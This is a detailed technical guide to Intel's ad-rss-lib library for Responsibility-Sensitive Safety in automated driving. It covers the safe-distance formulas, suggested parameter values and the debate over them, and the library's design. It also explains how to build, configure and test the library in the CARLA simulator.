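# Intel's ad-rss-lib and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in the CARLA simulator

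## The safety rules and the distance formula that the library computes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for safe driving. The rules define how much room a car must leave around itself, when a traffic situation becomes dangerous, and what each driver, human or robot, must then do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, then Intel's driver-assistance and self-driving company, published them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a safety argument that engineers could check by calculation, because they thought test driving could not feasibly provide one. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about thirty billion miles of driving, and changing even one line of the planning code would mean starting again.

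According to Mobileye's *RSS Explained*, Intel offered RSS to the whole industry as a starting point for defining safe driving. Intel also wrote ad-rss-lib, an open-source C++ library that runs RSS checks for an automated car, called the "ego vehicle". The surrounding system gives the library a list of nearby road users, and the library returns limits on the ego vehicle's lengthwise and sideways acceleration, according to Intel's *ad-rss-lib* project page. Intel archived the project on 7 August 2025 and no longer maintains it, according to the notice on Intel's *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety* page.

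Many automated driving researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. According to its *RSS* documentation, CARLA includes ad-rss-lib, so users can study RSS without implementing anything themselves.

### Five rules, three of them in the library

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built RSS from five rules of common sense. Mobileye explains them to the public in roughly these terms:

1. Do not hit the car in front. Leave enough room to stop if it brakes suddenly.
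2. Do not cut in recklessly. Leave enough room at the sides as well.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A driver with priority must still give way to someone who ignores it.
4. Be careful where the view is poor, for instance where a parked car could hide a child.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another, even if that means swerving over a lane line.

The library implements the first three rules. The Intel engineer Jack Weast announced it with support for those three in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*. Intel later added support for pedestrians and places without lanes, such as car parks, but still listed hidden road users (rule 4) and evasive manoeuvres (rule 5) as missing.

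The library does not enforce even the third rule in every case. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, illustrates the rule with a car that has right of way but yields because another car clearly will not stop. If the car without priority could have stopped before the junction, however, the library requires only that car to brake. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* page, the car with priority then gets no order to brake, even if the other driver ignores the requirement.

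### The distance to the car in front

Rule 1 turns into a formula once "enough room" has a worst case attached to it. In the case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose, the front car brakes as hard as the rules allow. The driver behind needs a moment to react, the response time, and spends all of it accelerating as hard as the rules allow. Only then does the rear car brake, and no harder than the rules demand. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front one. The smallest such gap is

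d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

where:

- v_r·ρ is the ground that the rear car covers at its present speed v_r during the response time ρ;
- ½·a·ρ² is the extra ground that it covers by accelerating at the rate a in that time;
- (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) is its braking distance, starting from the higher speed it has now reached and using b_min, the least braking it must apply;
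- v_f²/(2·b_max) is the braking distance of the front car from its speed v_f, at b_max, the hardest braking that the driver behind has to reckon with. The formula subtracts it because the front car also rolls on before it stops.

The maximum with zero only prevents a negative answer.

The formula compares the two cars' positions after both have stopped, so it is valid only if they cannot touch earlier. The condition that b_min is smaller than b_max ensures this. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap can only shrink until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the cases and calls the condition crucial.

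*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study that Intel supported, examines the case where the rear car has much better brakes than the front car. The original formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking. The paper's corrected formula also calculates the gap needed during braking and uses the larger of the two results. The problem does not arise with the values that Intel suggests for the library, because b_min is half of b_max.

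For two cars heading towards each other, the formula adds their stopping distances, because both cars close the gap while they brake. The car in its proper lane is allowed to brake more gently than the one on the wrong side.

### The distance sideways, and when a situation is dangerous

Rule 2 requires a separate safe distance, measured sideways. In the worst case, each car accelerates sideways towards the other throughout its response time, then brakes until it stops moving sideways. The distance is safe if a small margin still separates the cars at the end. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include the margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

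Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances between two cars are both too small, because a collision needs the cars to be close in both directions at once. Falling short of just one distance is normal in ordinary driving. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no lengthwise gap, and a car following another in its lane has no sideways gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) still uses this definition of a dangerous situation. Whichever distance became too small last determines the proper response, which is the action RSS then requires. For example, a car that was drifting towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and one that was closing in on the car ahead must brake.

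### Intel's suggested values

The library takes the response times and acceleration limits as inputs, so someone must choose them before it can compute a safe distance. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* page suggests a first set of values but stresses that they are "open for discussion/regulation". No authority had fixed them when Intel wrote the page.

| Parameter | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the ego vehicle | 1 s | A computer should react faster than a person |
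| Response time of everyone else | 2 s | Common-sense figure for human drivers |
| Greatest acceleration (a) | 3.5 m/s² | Ordinary cars reach 3.4 to 7 m/s² at low speed |
| Least braking (b_min) | 4 m/s² | Rule of thumb in German driving schools |
| Greatest braking (b_max) | 8 m/s² | The same rule of thumb |
| Least braking when a car approaches on the wrong side | 3 m/s² | The wrong-way driver should brake harder |
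| Greatest sideways acceleration | 0.2 m/s² | Lets cars pass each other in neighbouring lanes |
| Least sideways braking | 0.8 m/s² | Keeps the drift short but allows faster lane changes |
| Sideways margin | 10 cm | Covers small fluctuations |

The library applies the human response time to every other vehicle because it may have no way to determine whether a human is driving. Intel calls these parameter values a conservative starting point. That description fits the response times better than the other values. The maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s² is near the bottom of the range for ordinary cars, and Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s².

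When the ego vehicle follows another car and both are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it covers 13.9 m in its one-second response time, plus 1.8 m through acceleration. It is then travelling at 17.4 m/s and needs another 37.8 m to stop. The front car's braking distance is 12.1 m, so the required gap is about 41 m. If a human drives the rear car, the response time is 2 s and the required gap is about 77 m.

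| Response time of the rear car | Accelerating at 3.5 m/s² | Not accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 41 m | 26 m |
| 2 s | 77 m | 40 m |

Much of the distance comes from the assumption that the rear car might speed up at the worst moment. The ground covered while accelerating adds less than the higher speed does, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Intel compares these results with a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 25 m at 50 km/h. The two-second rule that Mobileye cites as the human counterpart of rule 1 gives 28 m. RSS comes close to either figure only with a fast response and no acceleration. With the same suggested values, two cars approaching head-on at 50 km/h need about 155 m between them.

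Intel considered two ways to shorten the gap. One is to rule out acceleration beyond the speed limit, which would cut the gap from 41 m to 26 m in a 50 km/h zone. The other is to drop the acceleration term whenever the ego vehicle does not plan to speed up. Intel decided against relying on the vehicle's plans, partly because a car can gain speed unintentionally, for example on a downhill slope. It also reasoned that if the formulas became regulation, the distance would apply whether or not the car planned to accelerate.

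The sideways values leave less room to spare. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has 0.5 m on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² over a response time of 2 s, it moves 0.4 m and reaches a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s. Braking at 0.8 m/s² takes another 0.1 m, which uses up the 0.5 m. Intel's calculation leaves out the 10 cm margin. With that margin, two cars with human response times would need 1.1 m between them but have only 1 m. The ego vehicle responds faster and drifts at most 12.5 cm, so it and a car with a human response time need about 73 cm. If the vehicle in the next lane is a lorry 2.5 m wide, the gap is 75 cm, about 2 cm more than needed.

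Lane changes are acceptably quick only if a car brakes sideways harder than it accelerates sideways. Intel calculates that if the two rates were equal, both would have to stay below 0.1 m/s² and a lane change would take almost 8 seconds. That is the time needed to cover 3 m while accelerating at a steady 0.1 m/s². If the car must also stop moving sideways by the end, the lane change takes about 11 seconds. At the suggested rates, it takes about 6 seconds in total.

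### The debate over the values

Maximum braking, b_max, is the hardest value to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a high value covers more of what real cars can do but makes the driving very defensive, and an infinite one would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. A low value keeps traffic moving, but the proof of safety no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than that value. They wanted regulators to set it.

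Measured braking rates do not make the values easier to choose. Weast's slides list six cars, from a 1996 Honda Civic that brakes at 8.19 m/s² to a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 at 12.57 m/s². All six brake harder than the 8 m/s² that Intel suggests. Using the Porsche's figure instead lengthens the ego vehicle's gap only from 41 m to about 46 m at 50 km/h, but from about 152 m to about 182 m at 130 km/h, where the German rule of thumb gives 65 m. Weast (2020) argues against planning for the best brakes on the road, because a car that always expected a race car ahead would be safe but of little use, and would worsen traffic. He sees the values as a balance between safety and usefulness that each society chooses for itself.

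Weather greatly widens the range of required gaps. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. The results ran from 1.4 m, for a rear car with excellent grip behind one with very little, to 727 m, for a rear car on ice with no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. No single cautious value works for both a frozen hill and a dry summer road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own bounds, and having the car switch between them. The mathematics stays exact within each set, but the car still has to detect which set applies.

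Other researchers have used different values. Hasuo quotes a published set with a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which cuts the gap at 50 km/h to about 18 m, less than the German rule requires of human drivers. *SafeCast* (2025), a paper on forecasting the movements of other road users, uses a response time of 0.8 s for motorways and estimates acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories. Dehler and colleagues vary the response time while the car drives, because radio delays slow its reaction when a remote server plans its path. Their system returns to onboard planning before the gap becomes unsafe.

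Later papers also change the formula itself. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), replaces the fixed pattern of accelerating and then braking with any braking profile that the two cars might follow. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, uses a variant closer to the physical limits. It treats the caution in the RSS distances as deliberate and right for cars on the road, but as a hindrance to finding test cases that are hard yet solvable.

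Intel warns that setting the library's minimum and maximum braking values far apart, though cautious, makes it impossible to take part in dense traffic. If a car keeps a 41 m gap where others keep 25 m, another car will tend to pull in, and the first must then drop back to restore the distance.

### What following the rules guarantees

RSS guarantees only that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision, so collisions can still happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be none if every road user responds properly and stays within the assumed limits. They also show that no car can ensure this alone, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them steers into it. Intel's *Overview* page likewise excludes collisions that result from completely erratic driving by others. Hasuo thinks it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, and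 sees it as useful for identifying who broke the rules after a crash.

The unsettled values therefore affect blame as well as comfort. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at exactly the distance required for a b_max of 8 m/s², and runs into the car ahead when that car brakes at 10 m/s². Under that b_max, the ego vehicle kept a safe distance and the front driver braked harder than the rules assume, but under a b_max of 12 m/s², the ego vehicle was already too close before the braking began.

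The library also protects less than the full rules do, because it leaves out rule 5. When another driver misbehaves, the library can restrict the ego vehicle's movement towards the danger, but it cannot work out a way around the danger. Intel acknowledges that this may lead to an accident that a swerve would have prevented. The planner, the part of the driving software that decides where and how fast to drive, has to find the swerve, and the library permits it as long as the swerve stays within the limits.

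## How the library turns a list of road users into driving limits

ad-rss-lib can leave the swerve to the planner because it runs beside the planner and never chooses a manoeuvre itself. It repeats its check at every time step. Gaßmann, Oboril and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of AV Safety*, presented the library at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in Paris.

### One check, step by step

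Intel's *FAQ* divides a check into three steps, which a program can call one by one or all together:

1. Extraction. The library pairs the ego vehicle with each object on the list. Intel calls such a pair a "constellation"; older versions and CARLA's documentation say "situation". For each constellation the library works out relative positions, speeds and priority.
2. Checking. The library compares the distances in each constellation with the safe distances, without regard to any other constellation.
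3. Resolving. The library merges the responses from all constellations into one and converts it into acceleration limits.

The limits are three acceleration ranges: one lengthwise, one sideways to the left and one sideways to the right. The library picks the lower and upper bounds of each range from the acceleration values that the user supplied. With Intel's suggested values, an order to brake means braking at 4 m/s² or harder.

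To merge the responses, the library takes the most severe one in each of the three directions. If the ego vehicle has to brake because of one car and stop drifting right because of another, the merged response requires both. This works because every response is a limit, and a car that obeys the strictest limit also obeys the milder ones.

### What the integrator must write

The library takes a finished object list and returns acceleration limits. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* leaves the input and output code to the integrator, the engineer who builds the library into a vehicle or simulator. The input code converts perception and map data into the library's format, and the output code adjusts the planner's throttle, brake and steering commands to fit the limits. Intel considers a general-purpose version of the output code impossible because every system represents its commands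 differently.

Intel's *Design for Security* also requires the integrator to cap the number of objects, choose how often to run the check, and make sure that each check takes less time than one cycle of the vehicle's controls. The library tests its input and returns a failure flag if the road description contradicts itself or a speed is outside the permitted range. The calling program must read this flag before it uses any limits. Such tests cannot catch a plausible mistake, such as perception placing a car in the wrong lane.

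Intel calls this arrangement "doer-checker", with the planner as the doer and the library as the checker. The check does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can change the planner, or train one by machine learning, without changing the check. The library never receives the planned action, although Intel's architecture page describes the checker as judging whether that action is safe. Intel explains elsewhere that the library instead assumes the worst acceleration during the response time. If the present state passes that test, no command within the assumed limits can make it unsafe.

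An integrator can also pass the results back to the planner. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, runs the library inside its planning module, which can use the results when choosing a manoeuvre.

### One road area for each pair

The original RSS paper measures positions relative to lanes, so that "ahead" and "beside" keep their meaning on a bend. Across a lane, a car's position runs from −0.5 at one edge to 0.5 at the other. This causes a problem when lanes differ in width, because the RSS formulas need a constant acceleration. In Intel's example, a 4 m lane runs beside a 2 m lane. A sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² is 0.25 lane widths per second squared in the wide lane and 0.5 in the narrow one, so a car crossing from the wide lane to the narrow one would appear to double its acceleration.

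Intel therefore merges all the lanes relevant to a pair of road users into one "road area", measured in metres. The two lanes become a single strip 6 m wide, and an acceleration of 1 m/s² has the same value everywhere in it. If another car is driving in a 3 m lane beyond them, its constellation gets a separate 9 m strip covering all three lanes.

A lane's length varies across a bend, and its width can vary along the road. For example, a half-circle bend with an inner radius of 50 m and a width of 4 m is 157 m long at its inner edge and 170 m at its outer edge. For each piece of lane, the library has only the minimum and maximum length and width, not the shape, so it uses whichever values put the two vehicles closest together. In effect, it enlarges the vehicles to cover the worst case.

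Calculating the movement in small time steps would be more exact, but Intel rejected that method because it would require the detailed geometry of every lane. With the road area, the library can calculate distances using only addition and subtraction, which suits the limited computers that run safety functions.

Uncertainty about a road's length can make the driving limits stricter than the real gap requires. Intel's *Construction of the RSS Scenes between two vehicles* describes two cars 17 m apart on a road area that includes a bend behind them. The library counts only 11 m between them because it subtracts the uncertainty in the bend's length from the gap. (Intel gives the bend's edges as 15 m and 23 m, which differ by 8 m, but subtracts 6 m.) With the suggested parameter values and both cars at the same speed, the ego vehicle can follow at about 22 km/h with a 17 m gap, but only about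 13 km/h with an 11 m gap. If the integrator cuts off the road behind the rear car, the library counts the full 17 m.

The output limits are also relative to the road area. A car following a bend accelerates sideways physically, even if it does not move sideways within its lane. The integrator has to convert between road-relative and physical acceleration. Without this conversion, enforcement code could stop the car from steering round the bend when the limits only forbid drifting within the lane.

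### From the map to a constellation

The core library also needs as input whether two vehicles are following each other, approaching head-on or meeting at an intersection. Intel wrote a second library, ad_rss_map_integration, as an example of how to work this out from CARLA's road maps.

The map code searches for the shortest route between the two vehicles and ignores the legal driving direction, so it also finds oncoming traffic. If both vehicles drive the same way along that route, one is following the other, even if the route passes through an intersection. If they drive in opposite directions with no intersection between them, they are approaching head-on. Otherwise, the code compares the routes each could take through the intersection. It reads priority from the map and, where there are traffic lights, from their current state. A car that might turn or go straight can produce several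 constellations at once.

Two options change the driving noticeably. One stops the assumed acceleration once the speed reaches the speed limit, or 5 or 10 per cent above it. Intel notes that this goes beyond the RSS paper. The other places virtual objects along the road edges, as Intel's *Handling of road boundaries* describes. The core library does not represent free space, so without these objects none of its limits would keep the car on the road.

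In *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps*, Intel does not claim that the map code is "complete, fully correct or final". An odd result in CARLA may therefore come from the map code rather than the RSS rules.

### Braking or a sideways limit

The proper response depends on which distance became too small last, so the library stores each constellation's last non-dangerous state. The integrator therefore has to keep the same library objects in memory from one check to the next.

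Suppose that the ego vehicle closes in on a car in its own lane until the gap is 30 m and both are travelling at 50 km/h:

1. The suggested values require about 41 m, so the lengthwise distance is too small.
2. The cars share a lane, so the sideways distance is also too small, and the constellation is dangerous.
3. In the last safe state the sideways distance was already too small, but the lengthwise distance was not.
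4. The ego vehicle must therefore brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The library sets no sideways limit.

If the car ahead holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at exactly 4 m/s², the order to brake lasts about half a second. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to about 42 km/h, and a gap of just under 31 m is enough at that speed. If the ego vehicle were the car in front, it would receive no order, because the car behind has the duty to brake.

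Suppose another car is driving alongside the ego vehicle in the lane to its right. Both cars are 2 m wide and in the middle of 3 m lanes, so they are 1 m apart. The lengthwise distance is already too small, but this is harmless while the sideways distance is safe. If the other car starts drifting left, the constellation becomes dangerous with the suggested values once its sideways speed reaches about 11 cm/s. The gap has barely changed by then, but the library assumes that the drift will get faster for two seconds. Because the sideways distance was safe in the last safe state, the ego vehicle must not move right, but it does not have to slow down or move left.

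If the neighbour pulls ahead and cuts in with a gap of 30 m at 50 km/h, the same rule, as Intel states it, gives the ego vehicle only a sideways limit, although a car is now directly ahead at less than the safe distance. This is because the lengthwise distance was already too small before the cut-in, and the sideways distance was the last to fail. The ego vehicle gets no order to brake for that car until the constellation has been safe again, so the planner has to open the gap.

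### Three cases at intersections

At an intersection the library works through three cases in order:

1. If the vehicle without priority could stop before the intersection, it must brake if necessary, and the vehicle with priority may drive on.
2. If it could not, the library checks whether one vehicle is far enough behind the other. If so, the leading vehicle may drive on, and the following vehicle must keep to the RSS braking pattern.
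3. If neither case applies, both vehicles might be in the intersection at once, and both must brake.

For the second case, the library needs a distance between vehicles on different roads. It takes the following vehicle's distance to the intersection and subtracts the leading vehicle's distance to the intersection and its length. Suppose the ego vehicle has priority and is 50 m from the intersection when a car 5 m long comes into view on the side road, 10 m from the intersection. Both are travelling at 50 km/h. The other car cannot stop in 10 m, so the first case does not apply. The library calculates a distance of 50 − 10 − 5 = 35 m between them, less than the 41 m it requires, so both must brake. If the ego vehicle had been 60 m from the intersection, the distance would have been 45 m and the second case would have applied.

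The library has no earlier safe state to use for a car that comes into view like this. The intersection check used to fail in this case, but Intel changed it so that the ego vehicle brakes.

### Car parks and pedestrians

The library can't rely on lanes in a car park or for pedestrians, who can walk in any direction. For these "unstructured" constellations, it calculates two areas on the ground for each road user. The braking area covers every place the road user could reach if it brakes after its response time. The continue-forward area covers every place the road user could reach if, after its response time, it does anything from braking as hard as possible to accelerating as hard as possible.

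In this model, a vehicle can change how sharply it turns only gradually, and after its response time it follows a circular path. A pedestrian can walk along an arc during the response time and then continues in a straight line. A pedestrian who is standing still might set off in any direction.

The library then looks at which areas overlapped at the last safe moment, and Intel distinguishes three outcomes:

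- Brake. Suppose that the ego vehicle's braking area was clear of everything that the other road user could do, while the other's braking area was not clear of the ego vehicle's continue-forward area. The ego vehicle could then prevent the collision alone, so it must brake. If only the two braking areas were clear of each other, both road users must brake.
- Continue forward. In the mirror image of the first case, the other road user must brake. The ego vehicle may continue without any limit, even though the constellation is dangerous.
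- Drive away. In some dangerous constellations the ego vehicle may leave, provided that it heads away from the other road user within an angle that the user sets. The permission ends if the other road user moves. If several road users leave no common direction open, the ego vehicle must brake.

The areas are approximate because the library samples a limited number of possible movements, joins the end points into polygons and follows each vehicle in time steps whose error grows with distance. Intel warns that the simplifications "might cause invalid responses" and that some parameter values might not yield valid areas. Anyone who relies on this check should rerun it with finer sampling to see whether the decision changes.

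### Failures that a tester can provoke

Because Intel lists what the library leaves out, a tester can predict several failures before running a simulation.

In the simplest test, a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van. The library checks only the objects on its list and sets no limit for what might be hidden, so the ego vehicle may pass the van at full speed. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the library requires braking of at least 4 m/s². Even with no delay, the vehicle needs 24 m to stop at that rate, compared with 12 m at 8 m/s². The library permits the harder braking but doesn't require it, so whether the vehicle stops in time depends on the planner and the enforcement code.

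The library includes no evasive manoeuvres. If the neighbour in the earlier example keeps drifting and the planner does nothing, the cars collide, even if the lane on the ego vehicle's other side is empty.

The right-of-way rule fails similarly if a car without priority approaches an intersection slowly enough to stop but then drives on. The ego vehicle gets no order to brake and can hit the other car. Intel attributes this gap to the missing evasive manoeuvres.

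The library also always assumes a sideways conflict between two cars crossing an intersection, even when their paths leave plenty of room between them, so it can order unnecessary braking. This error makes the ego vehicle too cautious, and an unnecessary stop can disturb the traffic behind it.

The map code treats a reversing car, such as one backing out of a parking space, as stationary. According to Intel's *ad::rss::map::RssObjectConversion Class Reference*, RSS as implemented does not support negative speeds, and the code sets them to zero. The code keeps the original speed, and a program can check whether the car was reversing faster than 0.5 m/s, but the integrator has to decide how to respond.

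### Releases and testing

Intel's release notes and Intel's final project page describe how the library grew:

| Release | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.x | Roads with several lanes and intersections; use from Python since version 1.6 |
| 2.x | Speed limits and the map-integration library |
| 3.x | Better construction of constellations; interface changes for CARLA |
| 4.x | Pedestrians and places without lanes |
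| 5.x | More support for building the library into larger systems |

PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, dates version 5.0.0 of the map-integration package to 9 July 2025, about four weeks before Intel archived the project.

Intel states that its automated tests run all of the library's methods and 80 per cent of its branches, the alternative paths that the code can take at each decision. This coverage does not show that the code gives the right answers, and Intel's *Releases* page lists several errors that reached users. Version 4.3.0 corrected the curve that a vehicle follows after its response time in unstructured constellations, and version 4.4.1 corrected the handling of the sideways margin. These corrections may explain differences between results from different 4.x versions.

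## Building and running the checks in CARLA

CARLA uses version 4.2.0 of ad-rss-lib, which is older than both corrections. It therefore probably uses the wrong curve for pedestrians, and it may use the wrong margin for sideways distances.

### From the simulator to the pedals

CARLA runs as a server, which simulates the world, and a client, usually a Python script that controls cars in it. The RSS check runs on the client side. CARLA describes the flow of data roughly as follows:

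1. The server supplies the state of the surrounding road users and traffic lights. This is ground truth, meaning exact positions and speeds from the simulator instead of estimates from sensors.
2. A component called RssSensor converts this data into the library's format, calls the library and returns the response to the script.
3. If the script asks for it, a second component, RssRestrictor, takes the throttle, brake and steering commands that the script was about to send and alters them to follow the response.
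4. The script sends the commands to the car.

The two components are CARLA's version of the input and output code that Intel leaves to the integrator.

If a script never calls RssRestrictor, the car follows its planner's commands and the script only records when RSS would have intervened. This is enough to find out how often a planner gets too close to other cars. A researcher can also compare parameter values by evaluating the same drive under several sets of them.

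A researcher has to enforce the limits to find out whether they prevent a crash or how much they slow traffic. After the first intervention, the enforced run diverges from the unenforced one, so the two can't be compared moment by moment. The researcher has to start both runs from the same state and compare outcomes such as collisions and travel time.

### Which version to use

The easiest choice is CARLA 0.9.14, the newest version for which CARLA's release notes list a ready-made RSS package.

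| CARLA version | State of RSS |
|---|---|
| 0.9.10.1 | Ready-made package for Ubuntu Linux |
| 0.9.11 and 0.9.12 | Ready-made package; library 4.2.0, with repairs to the Python 3 build and map import |
| 0.9.13 and 0.9.14 | Ready-made package; the check runs in its own thread |
| 0.9.15 and 0.9.16 | No RSS package, so the user must compile it |
| 0.10.0 | RSS no longer in the documentation |

CARLA versions before 0.9.10 have fewer RSS features. An earlier edition of CARLA's *RSS Sensor* documentation describes version 3.0.0 of the library, which did not yet cover pedestrians. That edition also warns that drawing the results on screen can delay the RSS response, and advises users to turn the drawings off for automated evaluations.

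Compiling 0.9.16 makes sense for someone who needs its other new features. This version also corrects a faulty comparison in CARLA's RSS example scripts, which users of 0.9.14 may have to fix by hand. The library's Python modules are now under `carla.ad`, so older scripts that begin with `import ad` need a small change.

### Compiling it on Linux

CARLA supports RSS only on Linux. On top of CARLA's usual build requirements, the steps are:

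1. Install the system libraries with `sudo apt-get install libgtest-dev libpython-dev libpugixml-dev libtbb-dev`.
2. Install the build tool colcon with `python3 -m pip install --user -U colcon-common-extensions`.
3. Install the tools that generate the Python bindings: `sudo apt-get install castxml`, then `python3 -m pip install --user pygccxml pyplusplus`.
4. Compile the client library with `make LibCarla.client.rss`.
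5. Compile the Python interface with `make PythonAPI.rss`.

The command `make package.rss` builds a complete package instead.

RSS is missing from the standard build because of ad-rss-lib's licence. CARLA's own RSS code is under the permissive MIT licence, but Intel released the library under LGPL-2.1. CARLA links the library statically, so its code becomes part of CARLA's client file. Anyone who distributes that file must let recipients relink the program with a modified version of the library. This duty applies to a company that ships a product containing RSS, but not to a researcher who compiles it for private use. An early CARLA document, *AD Responsibility Sensitive Safety model (RSS) integration*, warns that including the library may affect the licence of the resulting program.

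### A first run

CARLA's source code includes RSS examples in the folder `PythonAPI/examples/rss`. The independent project LunaticAI Driver based its own RSS sensor on one of them. A script of one's own would go through these steps:

1. Attach RssSensor to the ego vehicle. The sensor raises an error if its parent is anything other than a vehicle.
2. Start listening. The sensor loads the road map and then runs a check at each simulation step.
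3. Set the response time and acceleration limits for the ego vehicle, for other vehicles and for pedestrians.
4. Add routing targets, the points that the car will drive to in order. The sensor removes a target once the car is within 3 m of it.
5. Choose the road-boundary mode. According to CARLA's *RssCheck.h*, it is off by default. Switching it on adds the virtual objects along the road edges.
6. Read each response, and use it only if its validity flag is true.

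According to CARLA's *RssSensor.cpp*, if a script changes settings before the sensor is listening, the changes have no effect and the sensor logs an error. A script can also register a callback, a function that the user writes to choose settings for each road user in every frame, but it must do so before listening starts. With a callback registered, the sensor ignores the limits set for whole classes of road user.

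Besides the validity flag and the acceleration limits, CARLA's response object contains the state of each constellation, the library's input and the ego vehicle's motion relative to its route. All of it is worth saving, because the limits alone don't show which road user caused them.

The validity flag misses some failures. If the sensor is still processing one step when the next arrives, it drops the new one. If an exception interrupts the sensor's own code, the script gets no response for that step, and a script that doesn't check for this will keep enforcing the previous response. Comparing the frame number in the response with the simulator's current frame catches both problems, but not a failed check on a single road user. When that happens, CARLA's *RssCheck.cpp* logs an error, leaves that road user out and continues, so a response can be marked valid even if it omits a car the vehicle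 needs to respond to.

### CARLA's defaults against Intel's values

CARLA's code uses all nine of Intel's suggested values, unchanged, as defaults. The resulting distances can still differ from Intel's because the default callback makes some adjustments of its own.

By default, the RSS check in CARLA assumes that no car accelerates beyond 110 per cent of the speed limit. When the ego vehicle follows another car at 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, this assumption shortens the required gap from 41 m to about 32 m. A researcher who wants to use the formula as Mobileye published it has to write a callback that turns this assumption off.

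CARLA also increases the required sideways distance when the ego vehicle's average sideways acceleration exceeds the assumed 0.2 m/s². It then uses the measured value instead, up to 20 m/s². According to the code's comments, this is because a person may be steering the car, and CARLA's simple restrictor cannot hold it to the limit. At a measured 1 m/s², the ego vehicle's worst-case drift grows from 12.5 cm to about 1.1 m, and the required sideways distance to a human-driven neighbour grows from 73 cm to about 1.7 m. Two cars 2 m wide in 3 m lanes are 1 m apart, so a brisk steering movement can make an ordinary neighbour count as too close.

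The assumed acceleration of stationary vehicles is set to zero. Otherwise, a car waiting at a side road would always count as dangerous, because the library treats every intersection as a conflict. Once that car creeps forward, the calculation allows for the possibility that it could travel 7 m during its two-second response time, so the result can change from safe to dangerous in a single step.

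CARLA also checks all vehicles by lane and uses areas of possible movement only for pedestrians. To test the library's car-park method on cars, the user again needs a callback.

For pedestrians, CARLA assumes a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 2 m/s². With these values, a pedestrian who sets off from standing and then stops covers half a metre. The library calculates vehicle motion in unstructured constellations in time steps of 0.2 s. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in one step. The time step is the first setting to refine when a result looks odd.

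### What perfect input hides

Since RssSensor receives ground truth, a good result in CARLA does not show how the checks would perform in a car whose cameras or radar misjudge a distance or miss a cyclist. The callback can change how the library treats a road user, but not that road user's position or speed. To study perception errors, a researcher has to call the library directly with a deliberately faulty object list.

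Ground truth also spoils the test with the pedestrian behind a parked van. RssSensor takes every road user within range from the simulator, including those hidden from view, so the library has data on the pedestrian from the start and the expected failure may never appear. A callback can restore the failure by marking the pedestrian as "not relevant" until the line of sight is clear.

CARLA checks only road users within 100 m of the ego vehicle, or within the ego vehicle's stopping distance if that is longer. This range is enough for a car ahead travelling in the same direction, because the required gap is never longer than the follower's stopping distance, but it is too short for a car coming head-on in the ego vehicle's lane. With both cars at 50 km/h, the suggested values require about 155 m between them, or about 113 m if the assumed speed of both cars is capped at 110 per cent of a 50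 km/h limit. The constellation is therefore already dangerous when CARLA first checks it.

### Wrong routes and wrong priorities

The library needs a route for the ego vehicle. If the script sets no routing targets, CARLA predicts the route about 50 m ahead and picks a branch at random wherever the road divides. CARLA also chooses a new route if the vehicle jumps more than 10 m between checks, for example when a script moves it to a new starting point.

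If the planner is about to turn left across oncoming traffic but CARLA has picked the route straight ahead, the library works with two paths that do not cross. It may then detect no danger from an oncoming car that the ego vehicle is about to cut off. It may also give the ego vehicle priority over cars to which it should give way. In both cases, the library calculates correctly for the wrong constellation. Passing the planner's route to the sensor as routing targets avoids the problem.

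CARLA's maps do not link each traffic light to its lanes in a form that the code can read, so the code looks for lights whose trigger area lies on the ego vehicle's approach lane. This search can pick the wrong light, which gives the wrong car priority. The code also sets every height to zero before it matches road users to lanes, so a car on a flyover might appear to be on the road below. Before counting violations at an intersection, a researcher should check a few of them by eye.

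### What the restrictor fails to enforce

CARLA's pedal and steering controls can only roughly enforce an acceleration limit. When the library's limits require braking, CARLA's *RssRestrictor.cpp* releases the throttle and calculates the brake command from the car's mass, wheel radius and maximum brake torque. For a car of 1,500 kg with wheels of 35 cm radius, braking at 8 m/s² takes a torque of 4,200 N·m. If the brakes can supply 6,000 N·m, the command is 0.7. If they can supply only 3,500 N·m, the command is capped at 1 and the car brakes at 6.7 m/s² at most. The calculation ignores tyre grip and slopes, so a car on a wet hill may brake less than calculated.

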